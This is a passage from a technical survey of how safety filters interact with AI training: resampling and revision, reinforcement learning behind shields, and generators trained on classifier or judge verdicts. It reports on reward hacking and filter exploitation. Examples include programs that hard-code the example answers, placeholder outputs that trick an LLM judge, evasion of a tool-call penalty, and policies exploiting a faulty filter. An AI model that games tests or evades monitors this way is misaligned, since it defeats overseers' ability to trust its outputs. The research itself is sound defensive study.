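They tested this with a small Llama model on grade-school mathematics (GSM8K), harder mathematics (MATH-500) and varied reasoning problems (BigBench-Hard). They trained the predictor only on GSM8K. Each cell shows the best accuracy at any n, followed by the accuracy at n = 512.

| Test | Reward model alone | Caution alone | Both |
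|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 79.3%, 71.5% | 81.3%, 80.3% | 82.6%, 81.1% |
| MATH-500 | 11.5%, 8.5% | 13.6%, 11.9% | 12.3%, 10.1% |
| BigBench-Hard | 17.3%, 1.7% | 22.9%, 22.1% | 18.5%, 11.0% |

On GSM8K at n = 512, the combination was 9.6 percentage points better than the reward model alone. On the other two tests, ignoring the reward model and picking the most familiar reply worked best. Caution therefore helped even on unfamiliar kinds of problems, but part of the gain there came from relying less on a reward model that had become misleading.

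Two variations help explain why the method works. When the predictor network had to predict a random network's features instead of the reward model's, accuracy at n = 512 never exceeded 74.9%. More powerful predictors matched the reward model's features more closely but gave slightly lower accuracy, apparently because they also predicted the features of unusual replies well.

In one example, the reward model ranked a long, wrong answer first out of 1,000, and caution moved it to 996th. Yu and colleagues suggest it fell partly because it ignored the required format. They expect the method to carry over to safety but didn't test that. Familiar replies are more likely to be correct when the generator is usually competent, but a harmful reply in an ordinary style could look entirely familiar.

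### Revising with the filter's reply

When a generator revises a blocked draft, it can respond to what the filter flagged, so the new draft is not an independent draw. In the worked example, the filter blocks 9.5% of first drafts, all of them harmful. Suppose that all the revisions pass, but only 90% remove the harm, while the other 10% remove only what the filter detected. The system then delivers harm in 1.45% of cases (0.5% from first drafts the filter missed and 0.95% from revisions), compared with 0.55% for resampling. Revision is riskier than resampling whenever more than 0.55% of the revised drafts that pass are still harmful. Wachi and colleagues' theory assumes independent drafts, so it doesn't cover revision, but they suggest that repeated feedback could amplify a filter's errors more strongly.

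*Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement* (Pan, He and colleagues, 2024) tested revision on essay quality rather than safety. One language model played both author and judge. The judge scored a college application essay from 1 to 10 and gave written feedback, the author revised the essay, and the cycle ran five times. The experiment started with 23 essays written by people and varied how many earlier rounds each role could see. For each essay, three human annotators with a background in the humanities scored every version using the same criteria.

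With GPT-3.5, the judge's scores rose well above the human scores and stayed high, while the human scores fell in the last round. The judge and the humans agreed closely only on grammar and punctuation. With GPT-4, the judge's scores were also too high, but the human scores improved in the later rounds.

With GPT-3.5, the gap was clear when the author and judge roles had the same number of earlier rounds in context, and it was larger with three rounds than with one. When the numbers differed, the gap was not statistically significant. Pan and colleagues suspect that two copies of one model with the same context misread the criteria in the same way, so the author makes changes that the judge wrongly rewards.

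Another of their results suggests a different explanation. When the same model scored each essay without seeing any earlier rounds, its scores stayed close to the human ones. If the revised essays had exploited a general weakness in the model's judgment, these scores should have been inflated too. Most of the inflation therefore seems to have come from the conversation history, perhaps because seeing its advice followed biases the judge towards scoring the essay as improved. A safety filter that reads the whole exchange could drift in the same way over repeated revisions, but one that scores each draft on its own would avoid that error.

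## Reinforcement learning behind a filter that replaces unsafe actions

Unlike best-of-n and resampling, reinforcement learning updates the generator after every batch of experience, so a filter that is active during training also affects what the generator proposes later. If training does not favor safe proposals, the generator may come to depend on the filter for safety.

In this field the generator is called a *policy*, a rule that chooses an action in each state. Engineers often train policies behind a filter because trial and error could otherwise wreck the machine. The filter has several names. A *shield* is usually built from a simplified model with a finite number of states, while a *safety filter* works on the original, often continuous system. Aerospace engineers call it *run time assurance*. All of them replace proposed actions that could lead to harm, immediately or later.

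### The filter as part of the environment

Most training setups don't tell the policy that a filter exists. Oh, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering*, describe this arrangement as a *filtered decision process*. Let φ(s, a) be the action that the filter executes when the policy proposes a in state s. The reward and the next state then depend only on φ(s, a):

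reward = r(s, φ(s, a)), next state drawn from P(· | s, φ(s, a)).

If the filter turns two proposed actions into the same action, the policy receives the same reward and reaches the same states with either one. Its experience therefore doesn't show that one proposal was nearly safe and the other would have caused a crash.

Suppose a robot is half a meter from a wall, and a barrier filter caps its approach speed at 0.5 meters per second. Proposals of 0.6, 1 and 5 meters per second all become 0.5 and earn the same reward. If the task rewards speed, each of them earns as much reward as the best safe proposal. If the best speed for the task is instead 0.3 and the policy currently proposes 1, changing the proposal to 0.9 or 1.1 doesn't change the reward, so small adjustments give no indication that the policy should slow down.

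Markgraf, Sawant and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection*, studied filters that project each unsafe action onto the nearest safe one. Several unsafe actions can project to the same safe action, which they call *action aliasing*. The policies they studied learn with the help of a *critic*, a network that estimates the long-run reward of each action. An accurate critic must give the same value to all the unsafe actions that project to the same point. Its estimate therefore doesn't change across these actions in the direction perpendicular to the edge of the safe set, which is the direction the policy would have to move to become safe.

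They illustrated the effect with a simulated quadrotor (a four-rotor drone) in a single fixed state where the best action was safe. Without a filter, the policy reached that action after 50 updates. With a filter, the policy never proposed a safe action, and the filter's substitutes weren't the best safe actions either. A less accurate critic can do better, because its errors may give the flat region some slope.

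Engineers can instead build the projection into the policy and calculate how each change in the proposed action affects the executed one. The problem remains because the calculated effect is zero in the same direction. In experiments by Markgraf and colleagues, aliasing harmed this design more than the first until they added a remedy.

Exploration noise can make unsafe proposals earn more reward than proposals at the safety limit. Suppose the robot's reward is its executed speed, the filter caps that speed at 0.5 meters per second, and training adds random noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 meters per second to each proposal. If the average proposal is 0.5, the filter cuts the faster half to 0.5 and leaves the slower half alone, so the executed speed averages 0.46. If the average proposal is 0.7, the filter cuts nearly every proposal to 0.5, and the executed speed averages 0.499. Training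 would then push the proposals further into the unsafe region, because the filter removes nearly all the noise there.

Filters that hand control to a backup controller create different incentives. The backup's action may be poor for the task, such as a full stop, and each override then reduces the policy's reward.

### Testing for dependence

In *Ablation Study of How Run Time Assurance Impacts the Training and Performance*, Hamilton, Dunlap and colleagues (2022) asked how often policies become dependent on their filters. They trained 880 policies and evaluated each with and without its filter. They called a policy dependent if its reward and success rate dropped significantly without the filter.

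In one task, the policy balanced a pendulum within about one radian of upright. In a docking task, it steered a spacecraft to within 20 meters of a second spacecraft and had to arrive at less than 0.2 meters per second. The docking filter enforced a speed limit that dropped as the craft approached. The results below are for PPO, one of the two training algorithms used, with a filter that switches to a backup controller. Each row averages ten training runs.

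| Task | Penalty for overrides in training | Success with filter | Success without filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | No | 100% | 100% |
| Pendulum | Yes | 100% | 100% |
| Docking in two dimensions | No | 92% | 34% |
| Docking in two dimensions | Yes | 73% | 46% |
| Docking in three dimensions | No | 50% | 44% |
| Docking in three dimensions | Yes | 89% | 92% |

Hamilton and colleagues concluded that policies sometimes become dependent on the filter and that training with one always carries this risk. Runs that differed only in their random seed could produce either a dependent policy or an independent one. The pendulum results fit the earlier account of active constraints, since the reward is highest when the pendulum is upright, far from the limit. In the docking tasks, the policy earns reward for closing the distance and later rewards count for less, so the speed limit probably does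 restrict it.

The penalty was only 0.001 per override, against a reward of 1 for docking, and the team left larger penalties for future work. Across all the experiments, the policies that most consistently performed well without a filter were those trained without one and penalized for real violations. Training this way is an option only where violations do no damage, as in a simulator.

Some engineers see reliance on the filter as a benefit. *Learning When to Act* (2026) describes a controller that chooses both its command and how long to hold it, with the filter as a safety floor that the policy can use to its advantage. In one variant with a fixed holding time, the filter intervened on 80.6% of steps in a pendulum task, and the system behaved like a standard linear controller. Someone watching only the pendulum could easily have credited the learned policy with that performance.

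### A perfect filter costs no long-run performance

Oh and colleagues proved that a perfect safety filter need not reduce a policy's performance, although many researchers have assumed that any filter must. Their proof uses the largest set of states from which some policy can avoid failure forever. An action is safe if it is certain to keep the system in that set. A *perfect* filter always executes a safe action and never changes a proposal that was already safe. The second condition makes the filter "least restrictive" and excludes filters that deliberately add a safety margin.

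Besides a perfect filter that stays the same over time, the theorem assumes that

- every training episode starts inside the set,
- the system's dynamics and rewards don't change over time, and
- rewards are bounded.

Three conclusions follow. The system stays safe throughout training, whatever the policy proposes. Any algorithm guaranteed to converge in ordinary decision processes of this type also converges in the filtered one, if its usual conditions, such as sufficient exploration, still hold. If a policy comes within ε of the best possible return in the filtered process, the policy and filter together come within ε of the best return any safe policy could achieve.

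The key step in the proof is that the actions that can occur are exactly the safe ones, because the filter passes every safe action unchanged and replaces every unsafe action with a safe one. Maximizing over all proposals therefore gives the same result as maximizing over safe actions.

The experiments used a simulated two-wheeled car in Safety Gymnasium, a standard set of tasks. In the Goal task, the car had to reach a target without touching any of four pillars or crossing a wall. In the Circle task, it earned reward for driving fast along a circle inside the wall. Each method had five training runs.

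The experiments compared two filters, both built around a learned fallback policy. The *rollout-based* filter simulated each proposed action, followed by up to 100 steps of the fallback, and accepted the action only if the car could come to a stop safely. The *value-based* filter used a neural network's estimate of whether the car would remain safe. The rollout-based filter prevented all violations in both tasks. The value-based filter allowed some because of errors in its estimate, but fewer than two standard methods with no filter. Policies trained behind either filter matched or exceeded the final returns of the unfiltered methods, and in the Circle task the rollout-based filter led to faster learning and a clearly higher return.

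These results support the claim that filtering needn't reduce performance, but the theorem's safety guarantee covers only the executed actions, not the proposed ones. With a projection filter, wherever the safety limit is an active constraint, an optimal policy's action on the edge of the safe set can be replaced with an unsafe action that the filter projects to the same point. The new policy performs just as well with the filter but fails without it.

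The theorem also does not guarantee that training will find an optimal policy in practice. Markgraf and colleagues proved a similar equivalence of optimal values, but their quadrotor policy still got stuck where the critic was flat.

The guarantee also no longer holds if the filter makes mistakes, because the best policy in the filtered process could then be one that exploits those mistakes. In Safety Gymnasium, a violation ended the episode and forfeited all later reward, so a policy usually had little to gain from an action that the value-based filter wrongly accepted.

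### A drone that needed its filter

*Safety Filtering While Training* (Pizarro Bejarano, Brunke and Schoellig, 2024) measured how a policy's dependence on its safety filter changes with the size of the penalty for corrections. The policy controlled a simulated Crazyflie, a small quadrotor, flying a figure eight in five seconds. It earned up to 1 point at each of 250 time steps, depending on how close the drone was to the reference path. The drone had to stay within an area deliberately made 5% smaller than the path, so it could not follow the path exactly without breaking the limit.

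The filter used a model of the drone to plan 20 steps ahead. If it could not find a safe continuation after the proposed command, it made the smallest change that allowed one. During training, each correction reduced the reward by

α × ‖proposed command − executed command‖².

The filtered training runs also started only from states that the filter could certify as safe. For comparison, the team trained other policies without a filter and subtracted a fixed penalty β from the reward for each step that violated a limit. They trained every version with five random seeds and tested it from 100 starting states, with and without the filter.

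| Training | Return with filter | Return without filter | Chattering |
|---|---|---|---|
| No filter, β = 0 | 200.2 | 222.1 | 16.4 |
| No filter, β = 0.01 | 208.3 | 229.0 | 10.0 |
| No filter, β = 0.1 | 210.3 | 222.2 | 4.7 |
| No filter, β = 1 | 199.1 | 206.8 | 3.2 |
| Filter, α = 0.1 | 212.6 | 11.2 | 9.4 |
| Filter, α = 1 | 214.1 | 31.2 | 7.5 |
| Filter, α = 10 | 210.7 | 210.7 | 3.8 |
| Filter, α = 100 | 202.4 | 202.3 | 3.0 |

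With the filter on, the policies trained at α = 0.1, 1 and 10 perform almost equally well. Without it, the α = 0.1 policy loses 95% of its return, the α = 1 policy loses 85%, and the α = 10 policy loses nothing on average. Someone who tested only with the filter on would not have seen this difference, and might well have chosen α = 1 for its slightly higher return.

At α = 10, the average return was the same with and without the filter, but the filtered flights were more reliable. The standard deviation of the return was 14.0 with the filter and 50.0 without it, so some unfiltered flights must have gone badly. At α = 100, the standard deviation without the filter was 19.1.

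A policy can keep its full return without the filter and still be unsafe. With the filter on, no policy violated a limit during testing. When Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues removed it, every policy violated at least one, including those trained at α = 10 and α = 100, although larger penalties led to fewer violations.

The last column measures *chattering*, the jerky control that results when a policy keeps pushing against a limit and the filter keeps pushing back. It is calculated as the overall rate of change in the rotor commands. Larger values of the penalty β reduced chattering sharply. The penalty had much the same effect on policies trained without a filter, so most of the improvement seems to come from penalizing unsafe behavior rather than from training behind the filter.

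Policies trained behind the filter also broke limits in only about 0.2% of training steps, compared with 67% to 83% for the unfiltered versions. The rate wasn't zero because the team had softened the limits so that the filter could always find a solution. In a separate comparison, policies trained with all the modifications needed 2.5 times fewer steps than standard training to pass a return of 200, but each step took five times as long to compute.

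The researchers also flew a real Crazyflie on a task with a maximum return of 375. The filter was on, so these flights don't test whether the policies depend on it. The policy trained at α = 1 scored 316.1, against 263.5 for standard training and 311.7 for unfiltered training with β = 1. Unfiltered training with β = 1 also produced the smoothest flight. Training behind the filter therefore gave only a small gain over training without it using a well-chosen violation penalty.

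Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues don't consider a policy's dependence on the filter a problem as long as the filter stays on, and they advise never removing it. This is consistent with the theorem for perfect filters. It is less reassuring when a filter can fail or occasionally misclassify an action, because a dependent policy proposes many more unsafe actions for the filter to check.

### Two ways to charge for unsafe proposals

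A correction penalty restores the information that projection removes, because a proposal far outside the safe set now costs more than one just beyond its edge. The robot near the wall shows why the size of the penalty matters. With noisy proposals and a reward equal to executed speed, the average proposal that maximizes reward minus penalty is

| α | Best average proposal (filter's cap is 0.50) |
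|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.68 |
| 1 | 0.59 |
| 10 | 0.48 |
| 100 | 0.37 |

With a weak penalty, the average proposal stays above the cap because the filter cancels noise, which adds more reward than the penalty removes. A strong penalty produces a margin but reduces speed. The values of α aren't comparable with those for the drone, but the pattern is similar, including the loss of return at the highest setting.

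Engineers also have to choose between a fixed penalty for each override and one that grows with the size of the correction. Markgraf and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which policies trained with proportional penalties often did better than those trained with fixed penalties or none. But either kind of penalty changes the objective, so the policy that maximizes the penalized reward may not be the best safe policy for the task.

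The size of a correction is also an imperfect guide to danger. A slight steering correction at high speed may prevent a crash, while a larger one at walking pace may make little difference. *Learn With Imagination* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2023) therefore introduces S-3PO, a method that measures how dangerous the proposed action's outcome would have been. It uses a safety index that is zero or negative in safe states and rises with danger. At each step, a simulator computes the next state twice, once for the proposed action and once for the action that the filter executes. The *imaginary cost* is the index after the proposed action minus the index after the executed one. S-3PO constrains this cost instead of including it in the reward. The constraint applies to the highest cost in an episode, so safe steps elsewhere can't offset one dangerous proposal.

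Sun and colleagues prove that a policy incurs no imaginary cost when run with the filter if and only if it commits no violations when run without it, and that it then follows the same path in both cases. This holds because removing a filter that never has to act changes nothing. The proof requires deterministic dynamics, an exact simulator and zero cost at every step. If the cost is zero only on average, one unsafe proposal can send the unfiltered system into states it never visited in training.

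S-3PO was tested on nine simulated navigation tasks, with two training runs each. The comparison policy was trained behind the same filter but with no penalty for proposing unsafe actions. "Cost" in the table is the average total violation per episode after the filter was removed.

| Task | Overrides per step, no charge | Overrides per step, S-3PO | Cost without filter, no charge | Cost without filter, S-3PO |
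|---|---|---|---|---|
| Point robot, 1 hazard | 0.271 | 0.029 | 0 | 0 |
| Point robot, 8 hazards | 0.343 | 0.034 | 0.087 | 0.171 |
| Point robot, 8 pillars | 0.352 | 0.023 | 0.691 | 0.015 |
| Four-legged robot, 1 hazard | 0.028 | 0.0001 | 0.383 | 0 |
| Two-legged robot, 1 hazard | 0.032 | 0.032 | 0.354 | 0.344 |

S-3PO made overrides much rarer in every task except the one with the two-legged robot, where it made almost no difference. Without the filter, its cost was lower than the comparison policy's in six of the nine tasks, higher in the task with eight hazards, and zero for both policies in the other two. The tradeoff was lower return in eight of the nine tasks, where S-3PO earned between 1% and 22% less than the comparison policy when neither had a filter.

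Frequent overrides don't always mean a policy is dangerous. In the first row, the filter intervened on 27% of steps, yet the policy did no harm without it. The filter was probably cautious enough to block many harmless actions. Conversely, the four-legged robot's filter rarely intervened, but the policy did substantial harm without it.

Proposing fewer unsafe actions still reduces risk when a filter occasionally fails. Suppose a filter has an independent 1 in 10,000 chance of missing each unsafe proposal, and an episode lasts 1,000 steps. At least one unsafe action gets through in about 2.7% of episodes if 27% of proposals are unsafe, and in about 0.3% if 3% are.

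### Learning to avoid overrides without a penalty

Two papers from 2026 argue that a policy can adapt to its filter without a penalty for overrides, because it experiences the consequences of each one. Wu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Turning Safety into Competence*, trained four-legged robots for a touchdown game in which each tries to reach the other's end of a small field. A robot loses immediately if it falls, leaves the field or causes a collision. They first trained the filter against a simulated opponent that tried to make the robot fail. They then trained the game policies behind it, with no reward term for overrides.

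The policy trained with the filter won 76.5% of its simulated games and avoided safety violations in 90.0%. The eight comparison methods won between 37% and 56%. Four were policies trained without a filter, and the other four were the same policies with the filter added afterwards. Adding it raised the share of games without safety violations by up to 22 percentage points but changed win rates by no more than 7.4 points.

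In a second version of the game, with an attacker and a defender, adding the filter only after training sometimes hurt performance. The strongest comparison method won 68.1% of games without the filter and 46.0% with it, while its safe rate stayed at about 69%. The policy trained behind the filter won 77.5% of games and was safe in 87.9%. Against a human opponent, a real robot running that policy scored in seven of ten attacks and defended successfully in seven of ten defenses.

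Wu and colleagues explain the gap by saying that their policy learned to work with the filter and avoid unnecessary overrides, while the other policies kept proposing unsafe actions that the filter overrode. This is plausible for a game in which an ill-timed correction can make a robot lose. But they report no override rates and never test their own policy without the filter. The win rates show that the policy and filter work well together, but a policy that depended on the filter could also do well if the overrides happened to be harmless or useful.

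In *FAITH*, Zhang, Singh and colleagues (2026) trained the filter and the policy together. Their filter is a neural network that changes each proposed action as little as possible while keeping the predicted peak harm below a limit. If no action meets that limit, it looks for the least harmful one. The policy's objective contains only the task reward.

To measure the benefit of training through the filter, Zhang and colleagues trained another version of the policy without the filter, then added it. In the Car-Circle task, this cut the average return from 19.2 to 9.0 and the share of safe episodes from 100% to 98.4%. They suggest that safety fell because the policy proposed more unsafe actions, which filled the training data and made it harder to learn a good filter.

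On a simulated humanoid robot that had to walk without entering protected areas, the full method was safe in 99.95% of episodes and kept 97% of the return of an unfiltered policy, which was safe in only 80.4%. With a push at the start of each episode, the shares of safe episodes were 85.5% and 21.5%. The filtered robot sometimes fell away from the protected area instead of keeping its balance. These results are also for the policy and filter together. They include no override rates and no test of the trained policy alone.

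The two papers are consistent with the drone experiment, in which policies trained behind a filter with a weak penalty failed without the filter. The reward discourages overrides that lower it, such as a badly timed stop during a game, but not overrides that substitute the best safe action. In a simple FAITH experiment, the trained system does stay on the boundary. A body moves along a line between −1 and 1, and its reward is highest at −2 and 2, outside the limits. The filtered system moves toward a limit and brakes just in time. The reward is the same whether the policy or the filter triggers the braking.

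### When the filter is wrong

In the same experiment, Zhang and colleagues also trained a policy through a faulty filter. This filter, a control barrier function, limits speed to a constant times the distance from the boundary, but ignores the fact that the body can accelerate or brake by at most 1 unit. With a constant of 0.5, the permitted speed is always low enough for the body to stop in time. With a constant of 3, the filter permits a speed of 3 at a distance of 1, although the body can stop within that distance only if its speed is at most about 1.4.

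| Filter during training and testing | Return | Safe episodes |
|---|---|---|
| Best possible safe controller | −219.4 | 100% |
| Barrier with correct braking limit | −219.4 | 100% |
| Barrier that ignores braking, constant 0.5 | −241.4 | 99.95% |
| Barrier that ignores braking, constant 3 | −187.5 | 0% |
| FAITH's learned filter | −220.6 | 100% |
| FAITH's filter, safety weight cut to a quarter | −208.2 | 0.01% |

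Every episode counted in these safety rates began in a state from which the body could have stayed safe. With the constant of 3, the policy earned more than any safe controller could and broke the limit in every episode. This filter exploitation came from ordinary reward maximization, with the filter's error acting as part of the environment. Weakening FAITH's own filter by cutting the weight by three quarters had almost the same effect on safety, but cutting it by half left 99.99% of episodes safe.

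The task creates an unusually strong incentive for exploitation, because the highest reward lies just outside the limit and an episode continues after a violation. In the Car-Circle task, cutting the weight to a quarter lowered the safe rate only to 95.3%. A return above the best a safe controller could achieve would reveal the fault immediately, but engineers need to know the safe optimum to make that comparison. They can calculate it for a body moving on a line, but rarely for anything more complicated.

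## Training a generator on a classifier's verdicts

A filter that replaces actions affects training indirectly, through the reward the replacement actions earn. Developers can also use the filter's verdicts as the reward, so that training makes the generator more likely to write whatever the filter approves. Some published experiments do this with a safety classifier. Others use a different automatic scorer, such as unit tests, a reward model or a language model judge, and much the same reasoning applies to them.

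### One training step

A common algorithm for this kind of training is group relative policy optimization (GRPO). At each step, the generator writes a group of replies to the same prompt, say 16, and the scorer gives each reply a reward. The algorithm then calculates each reply's *advantage* by subtracting the group's average reward from the reply's reward and dividing by the group's standard deviation. It makes replies with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely.

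With pass-or-fail feedback, a reply gets a reward of 1 if it passes and 0 if it fails. If a share p of the group of replies to a prompt passes, each passing reply has an advantage of √((1 − p)/p) and each failing reply has −√(p/(1 − p)). When 12 of 16 replies pass, these are +0.58 and −1.73. With a threshold of 0.50, replies that score 0.10 and 0.49 both get +0.58, so a reply is not rewarded for scoring further below the threshold. If all 16 pass, every advantage is zero and the generator learns nothing from that prompt, even if every reply scored 0.49.

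A graded reward, such as the negative of the filter score, gives more credit to replies that score further below the threshold. Four replies with scores of 0.8, 0.6, 0.4 and 0.2 have advantages of −1.34, −0.45, +0.45 and +1.34. Four replies with scores of 0.04, 0.03, 0.02 and 0.01 have the same advantages, because the algorithm divides by the standard deviation, which removes the scale. Training therefore pushes scores down just as hard when every reply is already far below the threshold. Differences that small may reflect phrasing that happens to lower the score rather than differences in harm, but training reinforces the phrasing anyway. Some versions of the algorithm skip the division, so the pressure weakens as the differences shrink, though it never quite stops.

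Pass-or-fail feedback removes this incentive to keep lowering the score, but it still rewards a harmful reply that the filter passes by mistake. That reply's advantage is largest when passing is rare, and is 3.87 if it is the only one of 16 to pass.

### Where a trained generator aims

Although pass-or-fail feedback gives no direct credit for margin, a generator that can't control its score exactly still benefits from keeping some. Suppose an output aimed at risk level m has usefulness m. Its actual score is m plus a Gaussian error with standard deviation σ, and it earns nothing if that score is above a threshold of 10. The expected reward is

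m × Φ((10 − m)/σ),

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard Gaussian variable is below z. Aiming higher makes each passing output more useful but causes more outputs to fail. The best aim balances the two effects:

| Error σ | Best aim | Outputs blocked | Passing outputs that score above 9.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 7.8 | 14% | 7% |
| 1 | 8.4 | 5.6% | 9% |
| 0.5 | 9.0 | 2.3% | 14% |
| 0.1 | 9.73 | 0.3% | 99% |

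A more precise generator produces outputs that score closer to the threshold, yet the filter blocks fewer of them. An operator who tracked only the block rate would see steady improvement. If the filter underestimated risk by 0.5, so that outputs became harmful at a score of 9.5, the last column would give the share of delivered outputs that are harmful.

Penalizing blocked outputs helps an imprecise generator more than a precise one. If each blocked output loses 10 points instead of earning zero, the best aim falls from 8.4 to 8.0 when σ is 1, but only from 9.73 to 9.70 when σ is 0.1.

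If the reward ignores usefulness, the generator does best by aiming as low as possible. The incentive to aim lower fades quickly, though, because with σ at 1, an output aimed at 7 already passes 99.87% of the time.

The example assumes that usefulness keeps rising with risk up to the threshold and that training finds the best aim. None of the experiments below measured whether scores gathered just under a deployed threshold, so they provide no direct evidence of boundary-hugging in generators trained on verdicts, though several show filter exploitation.

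### Guard models as rewards

A guard model is a language model trained to classify prompts and replies as safe or unsafe. *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) describes one that can also label a text "controversial", and tests it as a reward for training a small chat model, Qwen3-4B. The training prompts were all harmful requests. The chat model first wrote eight replies to each, and the team dropped prompts whose replies were all safe or all unsafe, since these would have provided little signal.

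The first reward was 1 if the guard rated both the model's reasoning and its answer safe, and 0 otherwise. The second, a hybrid, gave −10 or less to an unsafe reply, −5 or less to a refusal, and a helpfulness score from a separate model to everything else. The team measured success with two other judges because the guard had supplied the reward. The results below are for the mode without step-by-step reasoning.

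| Measure | Before training | Guard-only reward | Hybrid reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe replies, judged by WildGuard | 64.7% | 100% | 98.1% |
| Safe replies, judged by Qwen3-235B | 47.5% | 99.7% | 86.5% |
| Refusals | 12.9% | 96.6% | 5.3% |
| Win rate on Arena-Hard (difficult user requests) | 9.5% | 8.5% | 10.7% |

The guard-only reward produced a model that refused almost everything in the test. Its outputs stayed far from the filter's boundary, and because refusals really are harmless, it wasn't exploiting the filter either. This result matches the version of the aiming example in which usefulness isn't rewarded.

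The refusal rate overstates the problem, because 2,000 of the 2,210 test prompts were harmful and a refusal was often a reasonable answer. But if the rate covers all the prompts, the model must have refused at least 64% of the 210 harmless ones. The small drop on Arena-Hard suggests that it mostly kept answering requests unlike those it was trained on.

Like the full aiming example, the hybrid reward combines a graded score for usefulness with a pass-or-fail limit on risk. After hybrid training, the stricter judge rated 13.5% of replies unsafe, while WildGuard rated 1.9% unsafe. Replies near a boundary that the judges draw differently would produce this kind of disagreement. But the gap was already 17 percentage points on the original model and shrank to 12 after training, so it may simply reflect one judge being stricter overall.

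*Self-ReSET* (2026) also addresses the refusal problem, but with a pass-or-fail reward. A reply earns 1 only if a safety verifier accepts it and it meets a condition against unnecessary refusal.

A model clearly exploited a cruder filter in *Agent Safety Alignment via Reinforcement Learning* (2025), which trains agents that can call outside software tools. When a user's request was malicious, a rule penalized any output containing the marker that opens a tool call. Under this rule alone, the model could still try to call tools by omitting the marker. The paper fixed this by also requiring a clear refusal, as judged by a separately trained classifier. This is a small instance of the "nearest unblocked strategy", since the penalty covered one form of the forbidden action and left a similar one available. More generally, training a model against a monitor can teach it to conceal misbehavior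 instead of avoiding it.

### Tests that accept the wrong program

Coding tasks make filter exploitation easier to measure, because researchers can run a program on many more tests than the reward uses. Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026), in *SimHack*, built two training environments with deliberate loopholes from a shared pool of medium and hard programming problems. In both, a program earned 0.5 points for compiling and another 3 if it passed either the full set of tests or a weaker check:

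- **Overwrite:** The prompt says that a function named run_tests() will evaluate the solution, but doesn't show that function. The model can write its own version, and the weaker check runs it.
- **Lazy:** The weaker check runs only the examples shown in the prompt.

A program that passes only the examples earns the full 3.5 points, the same as a correct solution. On a problem that asked for the number of ways to color a grid, a model's program returned the right answers for the three examples (3, 6 and 580986) and zero for every other input.

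The researchers defined hacking differently in the two environments. In Lazy, a program counted as a hack only if it passed every example and none of the other tests, which excluded sincere attempts that missed a few cases. In Overwrite, the label also covered failed cheating attempts and correct solutions that came with a rigged test function, such as one that accepts a program that always returns zero.

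Deng and colleagues trained two small Qwen models in 325 runs, which produced more than 19.3 million programs. They recorded the first step at which at least half of the programs were hacks. A model that hacked more often at the start sometimes took longer to reach that point than one that rarely hacked. The timing also depended on the learning rate, the order of the problems and chance differences between otherwise identical runs.

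Writing more programs per problem could make hacking start earlier, because training can't reinforce a hack until one appears, and a larger group is more likely to contain a rare one.

Hacking also took over earlier when easy problems came first than under many other orders. Deng and colleagues suggest that this order leaves the hard problems until late in training, when few correct programs compete with the hacks. The advantage formula is consistent with this. If all 16 programs compile, a hack has an advantage of 3.87 when it is the only one to pass, but only 0.58 when 11 correct programs also pass.

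In Lazy, wrong algorithms that happened to pass the examples were fairly common at first and programs with memorized answers were much rarer, but the memorized answers came to dominate. Both kinds earned the same reward on a given problem, so memorization probably spread because it works on every problem, whereas a particular wrong algorithm seldom helps with the next one.

These results show that optimization can turn a rare exploit into the usual output, but the environments made this easy. The Lazy prompt included a request for "the most minimalist" code that passes the examples, so memorizing them was close to the literal request, although the prompt also listed correctness as a criterion. The experiment also can't show outputs gathering near a filter's boundary, because the tests give only a pass or a fail.

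Extra tests don't catch every shortcut. *EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2026) gave coding agents 154 hard problems and withheld up to ten of each problem's tests. The agents were finished products and weren't trained further. In three cases, Anthropic's Claude Code, running Sonnet 4, passed both the visible and the withheld tests with a shortcut that didn't solve the problem in general. The withheld tests came from the same collection as the visible ones and had the same gaps.

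### A judge that completes the answer

A language model used as a judge can make errors that no simple test would. Salimi, Aghakasiri and colleagues (2026), in *Debate as Reward*, trained a model to propose research ideas. The model received a question from a real paper, and a judge compared its proposal with the paper's abstract. A proposal that matched the paper's main method earned a reward of 1, and any other earned 0.

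During development, the model sometimes learned to output a placeholder, such as "... the answer part ...", instead of an idea. The judge had both the question and the abstract, and it filled in the missing idea in its own reasoning. It then found that this idea matched the abstract well and gave the model the full reward of 1.

This example shows that a generator can exploit a filter even when the reward is only pass or fail. Salimi and colleagues also saw more ordinary kinds of exploitation, such as ideas that were very long, vague or irrelevantly specific. They tried more than fifty versions of the judge's instructions before replacing the single judge with two analysts who debate each proposal and an evaluator who decides.

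The comparison of the judges used 177 proposals from several training runs, labeled by seven experts. Precision, the share of rewarded proposals that deserved the reward, was 0.85 for a single judge, 0.906 for a version with one analyst, and 1.00 for the final system.

Perfect precision on this set is weaker evidence than it looks. Even if the judge had rewarded all 177 proposals without an error, its true error rate could still be as high as about 1.7%. The team had also used the same set to choose among designs, which favors judges that happen to do well on it. Most importantly, a model trained against the final judge will tend to find that judge's remaining errors, and proposals written for earlier judges may contain few examples of them.

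The exploitable error can also be in the software around the judge. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026) describes a system that repeatedly rewrote a judge's instructions, without changing any model's weights, to bring its ratings of code closer to reference ratings on a five-point scale. One rewrite replaced the whole scoring guide with a placeholder. The judge then returned text with no ratings in it, so the software gave everything a default rating of 3. Because 3 was closer to the average reference rating, the typical error fell from 0.96 points to 0.92, and the system adopted the rewrite.

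### Genuine and exploitative answers with the same reward

Reward models give graded scores, but a high reward is good, so the top of their scale corresponds to the bottom of a filter's. The curves described earlier show that true quality can fall while this reward rises. Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking*, studied which answers cause that divergence and tried to remove the reward for those answers.

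Two networks were trained against each other while the reward model stayed fixed. The *auditor* used the reward model's internal activations to estimate the probability that an answer was genuine. The *hacker*, a language model, was rewarded for answers that the reward model scored highly and the auditor rated as likely to be genuine.

The auditor's examples of genuine answers were ones that people had preferred. Its examples of exploits were hacker answers that earned more than the preferred answer but differed from the rejected answer in another direction, as measured by the activations. In a second stage, a new generator trained on the gated reward

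R × Aᵞ,

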